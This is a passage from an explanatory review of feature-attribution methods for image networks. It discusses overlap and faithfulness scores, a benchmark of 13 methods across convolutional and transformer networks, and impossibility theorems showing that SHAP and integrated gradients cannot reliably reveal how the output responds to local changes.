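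Su and Luo's results show the two kinds of score disagreeing. For ImageNet, attention rollout overlaps better with the objects than LRP does (0.36 against 0.20), yet in the patch removal test LRP is ahead. The same happened with the settings of their own method, which they tested on another collection, VOC 2012:

| Temperature setting | Overlap with outlines | Faithfulness from patch removal |
|---|---|---|
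| 1 | 0.105 | 0.447 |
| 2 (chosen) | 0.370 | 0.463 |
| 3 | 0.206 | 0.490 |

They chose the setting with the best overlap score, although another scored better on faithfulness. They acknowledge that both scores are proxies, because nobody knows the true attributions for a real network.

In medical imaging, a clinician's marking of the disease can replace the object outline. Comparing a map with this marking is useful if the map is supposed to direct a doctor's attention. As a test of faithfulness, the comparison has the same weakness as one with an object outline, and the weakness matters more here because investigators need to catch classifiers that rely on a hospital's watermark instead of the lung.

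The resolution of a map also limits how closely it can match a small marked region. Suppose a radiologist outlines a lesion of 20 by 20 pixels, and the map comes from a 7 by 7 grid over an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each grid cell then covers 32 by 32 pixels. Even if the lesion lies entirely within one cell and the map marks only that cell, the lesion fills just 400 of the cell's 1,024 pixels, an overlap of 0.39. A low overlap can therefore mean that the network used another part of the image, that the method marked the wrong region, or that the grid was too coarse. Covering the lesion and recording the class score would help distinguish these cases.

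### Thirteen methods on eight networks

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One network is convolutional and the others are transformers, some with convolutional parts. Every map explains the class the network predicted.

For the pointing game they used the box around each object. The boxes are large, and a random point falls inside one about 61% of the time. These are the shares of hits for the three methods that cover parts of the image, with Grad-CAM for comparison:

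| Network | Occlusion | RISE | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Swin-B | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

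On MaxViT-S, occlusion scores barely better than a random point, while on EfficientViT-B1 it scores best of all the methods. Grad-CAM shows the opposite pattern, doing well on MaxViT-S and poorly on EfficientViT-B1. EfficientViT's attention gives each position in its last grid access to the whole image, and Nishankar and colleagues found the activations there much more evenly spread than in Swin-B. Grad-CAM reads positions from that grid, whereas occlusion takes them from where the occluder is placed on the image.

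Grad-CAM's perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because a vague blob in the middle of the picture is enough for a hit. Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured how much of a map's total value lies within the exact outline of the object. A random map scores 0.18. Grad-CAM scores between 0.51 and 0.60 in the three cases where it had a perfect score, and no method scores above 0.60 on any network. The researchers left occlusion, RISE and LIME out of this comparison because of their computing time.

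The average times for one map were:

| Method | Time per image |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | 11.0 s |
| LIME | 1.5 s |
| RISE | 0.67 s |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 s |
| Gradient saliency | 0.032 s |
| Grad-CAM | 0.027 s |
| SmoothGrad | 0.021 s |

At 11 seconds each, occlusion maps of 1,000 photographs for eight networks take about a day. These timings are only a rough guide. SmoothGrad averages many gradients, so it can't really be faster than computing a single gradient. The time for occlusion depends mostly on the stride and on how many covered copies the software processes at once. RISE also needs many runs of the network, so most of the difference in time between it and occlusion probably comes from settings like these.

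The methods' rankings on the pointing game differed from one network to the next, with an average rank correlation of 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that rankings established on convolutional networks don't transfer reliably to transformers.

The conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on a single convolutional network. Of the 28 pairs behind the average, 21 compare two transformers, so the 0.35 mostly reflects differences among transformers. The networks also range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of architecture and size. This suggests that anyone explaining a particular network should test the candidate methods on it.

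The benchmark's faithfulness results suggest that default settings can make a test uninformative. One score measures the correlation between the map's values and the change in output when 224 features, less than half a percent of the image, are altered at a time. All the averages lay between −0.072 and 0.085, a range far smaller than the variation from one photograph to another, and a statistical test found no difference between the methods. Even occlusion, whose map consists of changes in output, scored −0.007 on ResNet-50. This makes it more likely that the altered sets of pixels were too small to have a measurable effect than that all 13 methods are worthless.

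RISE ranked best for stability when the researchers slightly altered the photographs, but this did not make its maps useful. They were nearly flat, so there was little in them that could change. Before scoring, Nishankar and colleagues removed the signs from all the values, so the occlusion maps treated regions that lower the class score as if they supported the class. This may have reduced the number of hits for occlusion.

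### Impossibility results for SHAP and integrated gradients

Benchmarks leave open whether a better method might pass all the tests. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large family of methods can't answer certain questions, however well someone implements them. The theorems apply to methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness is the property already described for integrated gradients, except that the baseline $\mu$ may now be a whole distribution of images:

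$$\sum_j \Phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb E_{X\sim\mu}f(X)$$

Here $\Phi_j$ is the value for feature $j$, and the last term is the average output over the baseline. Linearity means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's value depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The theorems don't cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME. They also don't cover single-patch occlusion, because its drops in output don't generally add up to the total.

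The question at issue is how the output behaves when a feature changes by a limited amount around its present value. One feature is enough to show the problem. Let it have the value 2 and let the baseline be 0. With a single feature, completeness fixes the attribution at $f(2)-f(0)$:

| Function | Behaviour near 2 | Gradient at 2 | Complete attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x/2$ | rises | 0.5 | 1 |
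| $\min(x,1)$ | flat | 0 | 1 |
| $2x$ up to 1, then $3-x$ | falls | −1 | 1 |

Someone who sees only the attribution of 1 can't know whether increasing the feature would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any local behaviour and any attribution, there is a network that has both. The proof requires that the baseline reach beyond the neighbourhood in question and that the type of network can represent simple piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks can.

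They express the consequence as a test between two hypotheses, such as "the output depends on this feature" and "it doesn't". Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting a dependence, and specificity the guaranteed chance of correctly reporting that there is none. For every complete and linear method,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each. The gradient does better at one narrow task, since it always shows whether sufficiently small changes matter.

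An obvious objection is that the guarantee has to hold for every network in the class, including artificial ones that nobody would train. In response, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for the simple functions $ax^n-x$ with a random $a$, under certain conditions, the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the attributions could be used to tell which features affected the output and in which direction. SHAP and integrated gradients stayed close to random guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

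The image experiment is limited because each feature was a single pixel. Changing one pixel barely affects a classifier, and people don't use heat maps to decide whether to brighten one. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the methods find influential regions. However, the theorem also applies to groups of features, so a region's SHAP value doesn't guarantee anything about the effect of moderate changes to that region.

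In the one-feature example, occlusion with a baseline of 0 also gives 1 for all three functions. This value correctly measures how the output changes when the feature becomes 0, but it is misread when used to answer a different question, such as how the output responds to smaller changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating a precise question and then running the network many times to answer it. If a radiologist suspects that a classifier relies on a watermark, an experimenter can change the watermark's pixels in several ways, without changing the rest of the X-ray, and record the predicted probability of disease. The experimenter can then do the same to equally large patches elsewhere for comparison, and repeat the test on a few hundred X-rays to get an error rate.
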